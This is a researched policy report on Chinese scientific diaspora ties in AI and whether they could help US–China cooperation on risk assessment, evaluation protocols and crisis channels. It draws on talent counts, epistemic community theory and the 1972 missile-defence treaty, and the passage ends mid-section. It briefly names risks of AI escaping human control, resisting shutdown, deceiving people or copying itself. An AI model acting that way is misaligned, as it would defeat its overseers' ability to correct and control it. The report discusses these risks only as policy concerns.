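# Scientific diaspora ties and US–China cooperation on AI safety

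## Who has professional ties in both countries, and how many are there?

A scientific diaspora consists of researchers who live and work outside the country where they grew up or first trained. China's scientific diaspora in the United States is especially large in artificial intelligence (AI). The Economist found that among authors from American institutions at the field's leading research conference in 2025, about 35 percent had a first degree from a Chinese university, roughly the same share as had one from an American university. Many of these researchers still have colleagues, former students and co-authors in China. The two countries lead the world in building advanced AI systems, and an accident or misuse in one could harm the other. The question is whether professional ties between their researchers can help the two governments manage these dangers.

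Three tasks make the question more specific. The first is shared risk assessment, in which experts from both countries jointly state which AI dangers exist, how likely or severe they are, and how good the evidence is. The second is agreement on evaluation protocols, the written procedures for testing an AI system, including how many attempts it gets and how testers score them. The third is crisis communication, which needs an incident channel, meaning an agreed line through which governments notify or question each other about a dangerous AI event.

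Diplomats classify the talks in which such work could happen by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts only, and Track 1.5 talks mix the two. A university researcher needs only an invitation to join a Track 2 meeting, but has no standing in Track 1 unless a government grants it.

Here, a cross-border tie means a documented professional relationship across the US–China border, such as co-authorship, supervision, shared employment or joint committee work. Ancestry, surname and place of birth do not count as ties.

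### Four kinds of career

Kaiming He is a Chinese-born researcher who has settled in the United States. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), reports that he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong and then joined Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory. There he and three colleagues wrote the paper on deep residual learning, a way of training very deep neural networks. Almost every generative AI model now uses this method. He has tenure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and also works for Google DeepMind.

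Returnees trained or worked abroad and then moved back. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author on widely cited papers with some of the field's best-known researchers. In 2023 he returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*).

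Other researchers trained only in China but have co-authors in the United States. Xiangyu Zhang, listed second on the residual learning paper, studied at Xi'an Jiaotong University from his first degree through his doctorate and then worked for Chinese companies. His tie to Kaiming He began in a Beijing laboratory and became cross-border only when Kaiming He moved to the United States.

Some researchers who are not of Chinese descent also have long ties to China. John Hopcroft, an American computer scientist at Cornell University and a Turing Award winner, has taught for years at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which named a computer science center after him.

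Only people like Kaiming He belong to China's scientific diaspora in the strict sense. Yang has left it, and Zhang and Hopcroft were never in it. Any of the four might know whom to contact in the other country, so counting only the diaspora would miss a good part of the relevant ties.

### Ways of counting, and their errors

Most published figures treat the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. The convention comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a project of MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank on China, which closed in 2025. It is practical because researchers usually publish their degrees and the same rule can be applied to everyone. But Sheehan and Zhuang call it only "a rough proxy", and it misses some people from China while including others who came from elsewhere. The AI scientist Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but earned her first degree at Princeton,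 so she is counted as American in origin, while a Malaysian who graduates from Tsinghua is counted as Chinese.

Counting by surname is worse because it measures ancestry rather than who works with whom. It includes Singaporeans and Americans whose families left China generations ago and who may never have worked with anyone there. In May 2026 SCMP, the Hong Kong newspaper, quoted a social media user who made a similar count, adding Singapore and "the many Chinese-American researchers" to China's share of a conference and concluding, half joking, that the field was Chinese.

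A third method tracks changes in an author's affiliation, the employer or university listed on each paper. Zegart and Johnston, at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, used it to study the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reconstructing careers from OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications. The method can catch moves that a list of degrees would miss, such as a year as a visiting researcher. It fails for people who publish little, and its results depend on how affiliations are assigned to countries. Microsoft Research Asia, for example, is an American company's lab in Beijing. In MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), one chart assigns institutions to the country of their headquarters, while another assigns researchers to the country where they physically work, so a researcher at that lab could be counted under the United States in the first chart and China in the second.

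The source of the affiliations can change a ranking. Nearly all these counts are based on the NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) conference. For the 2025 conference, AI World, a project that maps the AI industry, took the affiliations on every accepted paper from OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. That count put Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, instead used OpenReview career histories for a large subset of authors. Its top three were Peking University, Tsinghua and the South Korean institute KAIST. AI World has since replaced author registrations with a method it considers more robust.

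### What the counts show

MacroPolo's tracker covered the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences. Carnegie China revived the tracker for NeurIPS 2025 in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. The Economist made its own count for the same conference. In the table, "Chinese origin" means a first degree from a university in China.

| Conference and source | Authors in sample | Chinese origin | Work in China | Work in US | Chinese-origin authors working in China |
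|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 34% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | small random sample | 47% | 28% | 42% | not published |
| 2022, as restated by Carnegie Endowment | same conference | 46% | 27% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57% | 41% | 34% | 69% |
| 2025, The Economist | almost 4,000 | 51% | 37% | 32% | 68% |

The two counts for 2025 differ by six points on origin, probably because The Economist and Carnegie China chose authors differently. The Economist drew 600 papers at random. Carnegie China took the authors whose full career histories it could trace, about 40 percent of the 25,677 on the program. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers write those histories themselves on OpenReview and that Carnegie China processed them with AI coding tools and human checks. If people with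 Chinese degrees fill in their histories more diligently than others, Carnegie China's sample will overstate their share.

In both counts, about a third of the authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2019, and more than two thirds did by 2025. Smaller changes are less reliable. Carnegie China reports that the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, but its figure for the share of all authors working in America in 2022 is also four points above the one Sheehan and Zhuang cite from the original study. KrASIA, citing the Paulson Institute, puts the Chinese-educated share of top researchers at American organizations in 2022 at 38 percent. The Economist's figure for 2025 is about 35 percent, which would mean a slight fall.

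NeurIPS is also an imperfect sample of the field. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to get promoted, while much of America's leading talent works in secretive company laboratories. The people who work most closely on the most advanced American systems are therefore the most likely to be missing from the sample. OpenAI's credits for GPT-5 provide a partial check. Of the 483 people credited, who included designers and marketing staff, 15 percent held at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

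If The Economist's shares hold for the whole 2025 conference, about 11 percent of its authors, or some 2,900 people, worked at American institutions and held a first degree from China. This estimate covers only one conference in one year. Far fewer researchers have moved the other way. Carnegie China found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. None of these studies counts people like Hopcroft, who have American degrees and American posts.

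### Who stayed and who went back

Conference snapshots cannot show whether individual researchers stay at US institutions, so Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at those institutions in the 2019 sample worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or working as postdocs. The ten who had gone to Chinese organizations included two startup founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top Chinese universities.

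The result surprised many people because more Chinese-born scientists were leaving the United States in those years, across many disciplines. With a sample of 100 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between roughly 79 and 92 percent. The sample also includes only people who had come to the United States by 2019, so it excludes students who later chose not to come.

Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025) found that 24 percent of the contributors to DeepSeek's papers had US ties, and that 63 percent of those had spent just one year in the US. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors on seven papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had held some US affiliation, and most of those are now in China.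 Among all the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. The update treats this as partly a US failure to retain researchers.

The sample can't support that reading. It began with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it overrepresents those who returned to China. The Carnegie sample has a similar problem because it began with people who were in the United States. Neither shows how often Chinese researchers in general return. The Hoover study also found that time spent in the United States did not predict who went back, but only 13 people in its sample had spent five years or more there. The firmer finding is that more than half of the authors with known careers, at one of China's strongest AI companies, had no recorded affiliation outside China.

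The count here also depends on whether it uses degrees or affiliations. The Economist reports that no core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. In the Hoover data, only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had exclusively Chinese careers on record. The two groups may not be the same people, but even if they are, both findings can be true, because a researcher who spends a visiting year abroad gains a foreign affiliation but not a degree.

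### If fewer Chinese researchers train in the United States

Where people attend graduate school strongly influences where they work. In the 2019 tracker, 88 percent of Chinese-origin researchers who did graduate study in the United States stayed to work there. For the 2022 edition, MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that the figure was about 80 percent, and that about 90 percent of those who trained in China stayed in China. A student who never enrolls in an American doctoral program will probably never join the diaspora.

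The diaspora has not shrunk so far. Multiplying the shares in the table shows that about 19 percent of all NeurIPS authors in 2019 had a Chinese first degree and worked outside China, compared with 20 percent in 2022 and 18 percent in 2025. The conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the number of such people has almost certainly grown. Over the same period, Chinese-origin authors working in China rose from about 10 percent of the total to 39 percent. Their number will probably keep growing, since China already produces more AI-relevant bachelor's and doctoral graduates than the United States and, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), graduate numbers are rising faster there.

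Returnees are also becoming more common. The Economist found that 12 percent of Chinese NeurIPS researchers with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2019, and 28 percent by 2025. They keep their American supervisors and former classmates as contacts, so the number of senior people in China with American ties could rise for some years even while fewer students leave. Ties would decline later, because the professors and company scientists who now link the two countries mostly formed those links in graduate school. A generation trained entirely in China would have to build its own through co-authorship, visits and conferences, as far as travel rules allow.

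### People, papers and ties

All of these figures are counts of people, not of professional ties. A Tsinghua graduate at Google adds one to the total whether they write papers with former classmates every year or have not spoken to one in a decade.

Counts of joint papers come closer to measuring professional ties. *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (The National, 2025) reports that researchers in the two countries co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, based on data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. But the number of papers is a poor measure of the number of relationships. Two people who write 20 papers together have one tie, while a single paper with five authors in each country could represent 25 ties, or only one if just the two team leaders ever spoke. The total also doesn't distinguish papers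 on facial recognition from papers on testing whether a model can help build a weapon. None of these counts shows how many ties have been used for work on AI safety.

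## How do experts who agree across borders come to influence governments?

Researchers in two countries can agree about a danger and still have no effect on either government. Officials sign testing agreements and open incident channels, so the usefulness of professional ties depends partly on how expert opinion reaches them. The best-known theory concerns epistemic communities, networks of like-minded experts whom governments consult when uncertain. Political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, set out the theory. In the same issue, Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applied it to the United States and the Soviet Union, hostile powers that nevertheless agreed to limit their missile defenses.

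### Haas's theory

Members of an epistemic community share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. The scientists who campaigned to protect the ozone layer shared all four. They cared about the harm a thinner ozone layer would do, and they believed that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. They tested that belief using the methods of atmospheric science, and they wanted governments to control the chemicals.

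By this definition, a profession is not an epistemic community. Economists share a common training but want different things from governments. A narrower group, such as the followers of John Maynard Keynes, may qualify. Haas's definition also excludes lobbies, because he expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, and a lobby would not. In the politics of whaling, for example, the scientists who studied whales were separate from both the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners.

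The process begins when governments become uncertain, either because their success depends on what other governments choose or because they can only partly estimate the consequences of acting. They often fail to notice how little they understand until a crisis, or sometimes a scientific finding, disrupts their routines. They then need experts to explain how a physical or social process works. Haas distinguishes such explanations from guesses about a rival's intentions and from estimates of the probability of a single event.

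Experts frame the problem for officials by explaining what causes what, who would gain or lose from a measure, and which options cannot work. Officials still choose, but from fewer options, and they may come to see their country's interests differently.

Experts have lasting influence if they also gain posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory committees or international secretariats. Their view then becomes part of how those bodies work, and it can outlive the crisis that brought them in. The view can also spread abroad, either when experts in several countries each advise their own government or when one government adopts it and then persuades another. Haas expects a network with members in many countries to have more sustained influence than a national one, though the definition does not require a network to be international.

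Experts' influence on governments is hard to prove. Haas acknowledges that earlier research found science advisers in the United States had, at best, a slight and short-lived effect on policy. To show a larger effect, a researcher has to identify the experts, establish what they believed before the policy changed, trace whom they advised, and ask what officials would otherwise have done. Haas also recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not.

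### The treaty limiting missile defenses

Adler's case concerns the idea that two nuclear rivals could both become safer by agreeing to leave their cities undefended, which many people at first found perverse. If each can still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack, neither gains by attacking. Missile defenses weaken this balance. A country with good defenses might hope to strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left, and the enemy would build more missiles to make sure enough got through. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, writes that most American senior officers thought such theories "odd".

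American specialists worked out the theory mainly between 1958 and 1960. Some came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up by the US Air Force. There, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter studied how vulnerable bombers and missiles were to surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling contributed ideas from game theory. Many of the physicists had worked in wartime weapons laboratories and then on military studies. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, was staff director of a 1957 study of national defense and became convinced that no defense could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war.

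The arms controllers did not agree on everything. Adler describes them as several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, who included strategists planning to fight and win a nuclear war. Campaigners for total disarmament were a separate camp. In 1960 the arms controllers published their ideas in a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. The book edition sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies.

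The scientists were also gaining government posts. Wiesner and others sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. The committee of senior officials that coordinated arms control policy from August 1958 included the president's science adviser and the secretaries of state and defense. Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, the year Congress created an agency for arms control and disarmament.

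The arms controllers met Soviet scientists mainly at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. At the twelfth conference, in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defense and the arms race. A smaller Soviet–American study group, named after the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met for ten years from 1965. The two countries' national academies of sciences also held a series of meetings on arms control, but these began only in the 1980s, too late to affect the treaty.

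The argument spread unevenly in Washington. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted that each side built weapons in response to the other's, yet in 1967 the government announced a limited missile defense system. President Nixon replaced it in 1969 with one designed mainly to protect missile silos. Scientists testified against both in Congress. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favored defenses, complained that about 90 percent of the scientists who usually spoke in public or consulted part-time on defense were opposed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each.

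### How strong is the evidence?

The American side is well documented. Publications, committee lists and testimony show that the experts held their view years before the government negotiated on it and had posts from which they could argue for it.

The evidence for the Soviet half is thinner. For Pugwash's role, Adler cites the Udaipur paper and works that American scientists published between 1987 and 1991, long after the events. The timing suggests some influence, because many Soviet articles on changing military doctrine appeared in 1964 and 1965. But Michael MccGwire, another historian of Soviet strategy, dates the change to the end of 1966. The Soviet military paraded what looked like a missile defense system in November 1964, nine months after Udaipur, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected McNamara's case for limiting defenses when they met at Glassboro, New Jersey.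 The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may also have interested Soviet leaders in arms control more than any conference did.

Soviet leaders had many other reasons to sign, which Adler lists. The United States was technologically ahead and had begun to deploy missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. A treaty would confirm that the Soviet Union was now America's equal. It would also improve relations with the West and free money for the civilian economy, while still letting Soviet leaders compete in weapons it did not restrict.

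These motives explain a lot, since a country that is behind in an expensive technology gains from a ban on it whether or not anyone has persuaded its scientists of a theory. They explain less well why the United States, which was ahead, offered to give up most of its defenses. Cost and opposition in Congress also played a part, but the scientists had helped to create that opposition, and the arms controllers' theory supplied the reason for treating defense as a danger. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that Americans thought differently about nuclear weapons partly because technology had forced them to, and partly because they had spent a decade "thinking and talking and writing" about them. The case therefore supports the strong claim that American experts led their own government to make the proposal. It supports only a weaker claim about Pugwash, that the meetings probably helped some Soviet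 scientists understand the proposal before their government considered it.

Experts did not always have this much influence, even when US–Russian relations were warmer. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on US–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, studies a network of scientists and strategists who supported joint programs on arms control and nonproliferation. Many of those programs faltered, which most explanations attribute to high-level politics and changing national interests.

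### Objections to the theory

Governments may choose experts who tell them what they want to hear, in which case the advice will match the policy without having changed it. Haas accepts that this happens, and adds that leaders sometimes consult experts to have someone to blame later. But he argues that leaders facing a new problem often do not know which policy would serve them, and that experts brought in for political reasons may push the policy further than the leaders intended. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) argues that governments and experts often work in synergy. That is plausible, but it makes the experts' own contribution harder to isolate. The most convincing cases of influence are those in which experts gave unwelcome advice. Haas mentions corporate atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings on ozone against their company's immediate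 economic interests.

Haas concedes that disagreement among experts is a more serious difficulty. When the evidence is ambiguous and specialists split into camps, politicians tend to decide on political grounds. Cross hypothesizes that a more cohesive community will have more influence, but notes that most research on the theory had consisted of single case studies, which cannot test this claim well. Complete unity may be unnecessary, since the factions among Adler's arms controllers needed to agree only on the questions the government had to decide.

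Experts who agree with one another do not always favor cooperation between governments. In one of Haas's examples, governments were considering joint arrangements to manage trade in commodities. The specialists agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

A third criticism is that access matters more than knowledge. Löblová (2018) writes in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* that public health experts tend to blame their own poor communication when governments ignore them, whereas political scientists look for other explanations in the policy process. Governments have reacted differently to the same expert evidence. Haas himself says that the effect of shared knowledge depends on whether the people who hold it can gain and use power inside the bureaucracy. Nearly thirty years after Haas wrote, Christensen (2020) still called for closer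 study of the administrative side of expert influence in *Expert knowledge and policymaking*.

Advisers who have access to government must still decide what to recommend. Haas cites research by the sociologist Diana Crane on international scientific associations, in which experts' shared beliefs affected outcomes more than the organizations through which they worked. Cross describes research on European acid rain policy which found that experts have more influence early in policymaking. At that stage a shared explanation can still shape the debate, but later the experts need allies who can keep a proposal under consideration.

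Adler has since also criticized the original research program as incomplete because it concentrated on how experts frame issues and persuade people but neglected practice, according to Faculti's *epistemic communities of practice* (2023), a page introducing an interview. Practice matters in work such as testing AI systems, where two groups could accept the same principle and still run their tests in incompatible ways.

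### A four-part test

Haas's theory and the objections to it suggest four conditions under which experts in two rival countries are likely to affect what both governments do.

| Condition | What would count as evidence | Arms control before the 1972 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Experts in both countries give the same account of what causes the danger and what would reduce it | Common ground among the Americans; Soviet agreement is hard to date |
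| Access on both sides | Experts in each country hold official posts or regularly advise people who do | Well documented in Washington, much less so in Moscow |
| Official uncertainty | Officials want an explanation and have not settled on a policy | High, especially over how each side would respond to the other's defenses |
| Independence | Experts give advice that their employer or government does not want, and revise it when the evidence changes | Many Americans had worked on military studies, but their advice went against most senior officers' views |

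Meeting all four conditions would not guarantee an agreement, because the experts might advise against one or leaders might have stronger reasons to refuse. If an agreement came about with one of the conditions unmet, there would be reason to doubt that experts had caused it.

### Do AI safety researchers pass?

The evidence that experts in the two countries agree is mixed. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. They found concern in each about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities, and about AI that escapes human control. Computer scientists at Peking University, for instance, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. But Wasil and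 Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and did not set out to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. Their collection therefore shows that some experts in both countries are worried, but not how common such experts are or how far they agree with their colleagues.

Some of the field's most eminent people openly disagree. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that losing control of AI could become possible within a few years. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover as far-fetched.

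Haas holds that officials mainly need an account of how a danger would arise. Two researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and 20 percent may give the same account, and they may both want developers to check whether a model can copy itself to other computers. But many disputes about likelihood are disputes about causes, such as whether a capable system would resist being shut down or whether current methods can produce one. People divided on those questions lack the shared causal beliefs that Haas's theory requires of an epistemic community. AI researchers as a whole are therefore a profession in Haas's sense, rather than an epistemic community. Those who accept the argument about loss of control and want governments to act on it may form an epistemic community within that profession.

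"Safety" can mean different things in China and the United States. Chinese standards for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, count content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main security risks. American experts who want to test for dangerous capabilities would not consider screening for such content part of the same task.

There is evidence in both countries that researchers have access to government, but it is incomplete. American legislators have taken testimony from several prominent researchers. In China, the committee that writes national cybersecurity standards told AI providers in an official 2024 document to pay attention to long-term risks, including models able to deceive people or replicate themselves, but it is unclear from the document who added this concern. Wasil and Durgin deliberately favored people likely to advise governments, so their sample cannot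 be used to measure how much access safety researchers have in general. Joint meetings such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, do not by themselves show that officials in either government act on what the scientists say.

Official uncertainty is the easiest condition to meet. In 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators noted that experts had no widely accepted definition of artificial general intelligence, and asked congressional committees to assess how likely it was and how dangerous it would be. Their request is close to the demand for explanation that Haas describes. But governments also see AI as a source of wealth and military power. Earlier studies that Haas reviews found that links between officials and experts across borders weakened as an issue became more prominent and national leaders took charge of it. An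 alarming incident could therefore lead officials to seek expert advice while leaving the experts less free to work with foreigners.

Independence is difficult to judge because so many of the relevant people work for AI companies. Nearly half of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still at American institutions in 2025 worked in industry. Researchers in China may also depend on companies, or on universities that answer to the state. Neither kind of employer disqualifies an adviser, as the corporate ozone scientists showed. A record of advice against the employer's interests would be useful evidence of independence, but such advice can be hard to identify. A company researcher who calls for strict rules may be acting against the company's interests, or supporting rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

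### Why an epistemic community is not a diaspora

The arms control case did not depend on a diaspora. The community Adler describes formed inside the United States, and its members met Soviet scientists at conferences. At least one member of Eisenhower's science committee, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, came from the Russian Empire, but the Americans did not need former classmates in Moscow to present a paper at Udaipur.

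Members of a diaspora do not necessarily share a view of risk. Training in the same field may give them similar standards for judging evidence, which is one of Haas's four features, but it does not give them the same values or policy aims. The residual learning paper by Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang and their colleagues shows that they worked together and used a common method, but not whether He or Zhang worries about losing control of AI.

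Diaspora ties affect access more directly than they affect the other three conditions. A researcher in California may have a former supervisor or student in Beijing who now advises the Chinese government, and can ask that person for an introduction or an explanation. Whether the two agree about the dangers of AI depends on the evidence and arguments they exchange.

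## What does a scientific diaspora carry between countries?

In the 1960s and 1970s, most discussion of scientists who emigrated was about loss. One country paid for their education and another got their work, which economists and officials called brain drain. China's leaders took a more relaxed view when the country reopened to the world. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 1978 Deng Xiaoping proposed sending thousands of students and researchers abroad. He did not regard brain drain as a problem as long as a tenth of them came back.

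In the late 1990s Jean-Baptiste Meyer, a French socio-economist, and Mercy Brown, at the University of Cape Town, argued that a country could benefit from the knowledge and contacts of its emigrant scientists even if they never came back. This approach is known as the diaspora option. A diaspora knowledge network is the set of links through which emigrant researchers pass knowledge, contacts and opportunities to and from their country of origin. Brown (1999), in *The diaspora option*, searched the Internet for organized networks of this kind and found 35, of which only 12 strictly qualified as scientific or intellectual. Brown judged the approach viable, with some pitfalls. But the study relied on the information available about each network, which could show that the network existed but not how much its members exchanged.

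Meyer (2003), in *Policy implications of the brain drain's changing face*, wrote that a growing number of specialists, many of whom used the phrase "brain circulation", saw the movement of skilled people as normal and thought governments should manage it rather than try to stop it. *Countering Brain Drain Through Circulation and Linkage*, an article on China and India, uses "brain circulation" only for people who return and "brain linkage" for contributions from those who stay abroad. Yang Zhilin's return to China after his American doctorate is an example of circulation. If Kaiming He advised former colleagues in Beijing from MIT, that would be linkage. The Chinese government has pursued both. Its Chunhui Program of 1996 paid for short working visits by Chinese scientists living abroad, while the Thousand Talents Program of 2008 tried to bring them home.

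In 2001, AnnaLee Saxenian of the University of California, Berkeley, ran the first large survey of foreign-born professionals in Silicon Valley. *Local and Global Networks of Immigrant Professionals in Silicon Valley*, by Saxenian, Motoyama and Quan, reports that 2,273 members of 17 immigrant professional associations replied, a response rate of 21 percent. Among the foreign-born, 82 percent shared information about technology with friends, classmates or business associates in their country of birth, but only 28 percent did so regularly. Among those born in Mainland China, 20 percent did so regularly.

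These figures are probably too high for immigrant engineers as a whole. At most a third of the region's Chinese and Indian professionals belonged to such associations, and Saxenian and colleagues acknowledge that the most active members were overrepresented. Norm Matloff, a computer scientist and critic of the American visa program for skilled workers, objected that the associations were mainly for entrepreneurs, so it was unsurprising that many respondents had invested in companies at home.

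### How a tie helps

A common language makes it easier to exchange knowledge. In *The Role of Immigrant Scientists and Entrepreneurs in International Technology Transfer*, an MIT doctoral thesis in economics, Kerr (2005) cites earlier research showing that countries with a common language cite each other's patents more and gain more from each other's research. Most AI researchers can already read technical English, so diaspora scientists probably help them more by explaining context. Someone who has worked in both countries can warn an American colleague that a Chinese standard on AI "security" also covers political content, or tell a Chinese colleague which American agency has the authority to make a promise.

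People who have worked together also know whether the other person reports failed experiments, admits mistakes and keeps confidences. None of the large studies measures this trust directly. The Silicon Valley survey provides weak evidence that the trust comes more from work than from kinship: 57 percent of respondents from Mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong rated business associates as a very important source of business and technology information, compared with 47 percent for family and friends.

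When two people trust each other, either can help a third person by introducing them to the other. A researcher may ignore a stranger's email about a possible AI accident but will probably reply if a former supervisor forwards it. Saxenian and colleagues found that 35 percent of respondents from Mainland China had helped arrange business contracts there, which involves more than an introduction but usually begins with one.

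Fourth, a tie can carry tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and usually passes between people who work together. Kerr gives the example of the atomic bomb. Basic designs are on the internet, but efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on the scientists who know how to turn those designs into a weapon. Testing an AI system also takes tacit knowledge. A written protocol can specify the tasks and the scoring, but an experienced tester will notice when a model has failed only because someone set up its tools badly.

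### Evidence from patents

Kerr tried to detect such flows in patents. A patent application must list the earlier inventions it builds on, so citations give a rough record of whose work the inventor knew. Kerr used a database of names to assign inventors to nine ethnic groups, including Chinese, Indian and Russian. He then took US patents filed between 1985 and 1997 by inventors living abroad, and counted their citations of US inventors' patents from the preceding ten years. He left out citations within a single company because they would have reflected its internal communications.

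After adjusting for the technology classes of the citing and cited patents, Kerr found that foreign inventors cited US inventors of their own ethnicity 50 percent more often than other US inventors. The adjustment was needed because inventors mostly cite work in their own field, and inventors of one ethnicity may concentrate in the same industries at home and in America. The ethnic effect was strongest for patents that were four to five years old.

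Other economists had criticized the official technology classes as too broad to rule out specialization. Kerr responded with another method, comparing citations added by inventors with those added by patent examiners, and found an effect of similar size. A more basic limitation is that whether two inventors have ever met can't be inferred from their names, so the result is an average difference between large groups, not evidence of any particular professional tie.

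The published version of the study, *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion* (Kerr, 2008), also estimates the economic effect of these flows. When a country's scientific integration with the United States, measured through inventors of the same ethnicity there, grew by 10 percent, its manufacturing output rose by an estimated 1 to 3 percent. The effect was particularly strong in high-tech industries and among Chinese economies. Causation could run the other way, since a country with a booming industry may also train more scientists who then emigrate. Kerr therefore used changes in US immigration quotas. The Immigration Act of 1990 let in many more scientists and engineers from countries that the old quotas had held back, for reasons unrelated to how well any particular foreign industry was doing. This analysis also found that output rose with scientific integration.

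### Do researchers who move keep their old colleagues?

Publication records make it possible to follow individual people, which Kerr's group-level data did not. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2023), AlShebli, Memon and colleagues traced 362,929 AI scientists from 2000 to 2021. They counted a scientist as having moved from the United States to China if they had published AI papers from an American address and then began publishing from a Chinese one. They compared these people with researchers in China who had not come from the United States but had similar career lengths, output and citations.

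The researchers who had moved to China collaborated with US-based co-authors at a rate of 54 percent, compared with less than 3 percent in the matched group. Researchers who had moved from China to the United States collaborated with co-authors in China at a rate of 42 percent, compared with 1.5 percent.

Part of this gap is inevitable, because everyone who moved had already published in the other country and probably had colleagues there, whereas many of the matched researchers may never have worked abroad. Some papers that appeared after a move must also have been started before it, but that can't explain collaboration ten years later. Among researchers who had moved to China, the rate fell from 57 percent just after the move to about 36 percent a decade later. Among those who had moved to the United States, it rose from 45 to 51 percent, perhaps because the rapid growth of Chinese AI research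 gave them more potential partners.

Cao and colleagues asked whether returnees work with foreigners in general or with people from the country they returned from. They used Scopus, a large database of scientific papers in all fields, and identified movers by the addresses on their papers. The table gives each group's share of joint papers in 2017.

| Group | Share of US–China papers | Share of EU–China papers |
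|---|---|---|
| Returned to China from the US | 18% | 7% |
| Returned to China from the EU | 3% | 17% |
| Moved from China to the US | 24% | 15% |
| Moved from China to the EU | 9% | 18% |

Scientists who had returned to China from the United States accounted for six times as large a share of US–China papers as those who had returned from Europe, though there were fewer than twice as many of them. Returnees from Europe accounted for the larger share of Europe–China papers. Cao and colleagues attribute this pattern to "scientific social capital", the contacts people build where they have worked. Talent alone does not easily explain the pattern, because it should make a returnee about equally attractive to partners on both continents.

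At least 58 percent of the US–China papers came from neither returnees from the United States nor people who had moved there from China. Some of the authors will have been movers whom the method missed, because it identifies people as having come from China only if they published there before leaving, and most Chinese scientists in the United States who had doctorates had earned them at American universities. Other authors, like John Hopcroft, had ties to China but hadn't come from there. Cao and colleagues also counted a student on a short visit the same as a professor who had spent years abroad, so their figures can't show how long a stay must be to produce a lasting tie.

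### Brokers and what happens when they leave

A few well-connected people can matter more than the total number of ties. A broker connects groups that would otherwise have little or no contact. Network researchers measure this role with betweenness centrality, which gives a person one point for each pair of other people whose shortest chain of contacts runs through them. If a pair has several equally short chains, the person gets a fraction of a point equal to the share of those chains that run through them.

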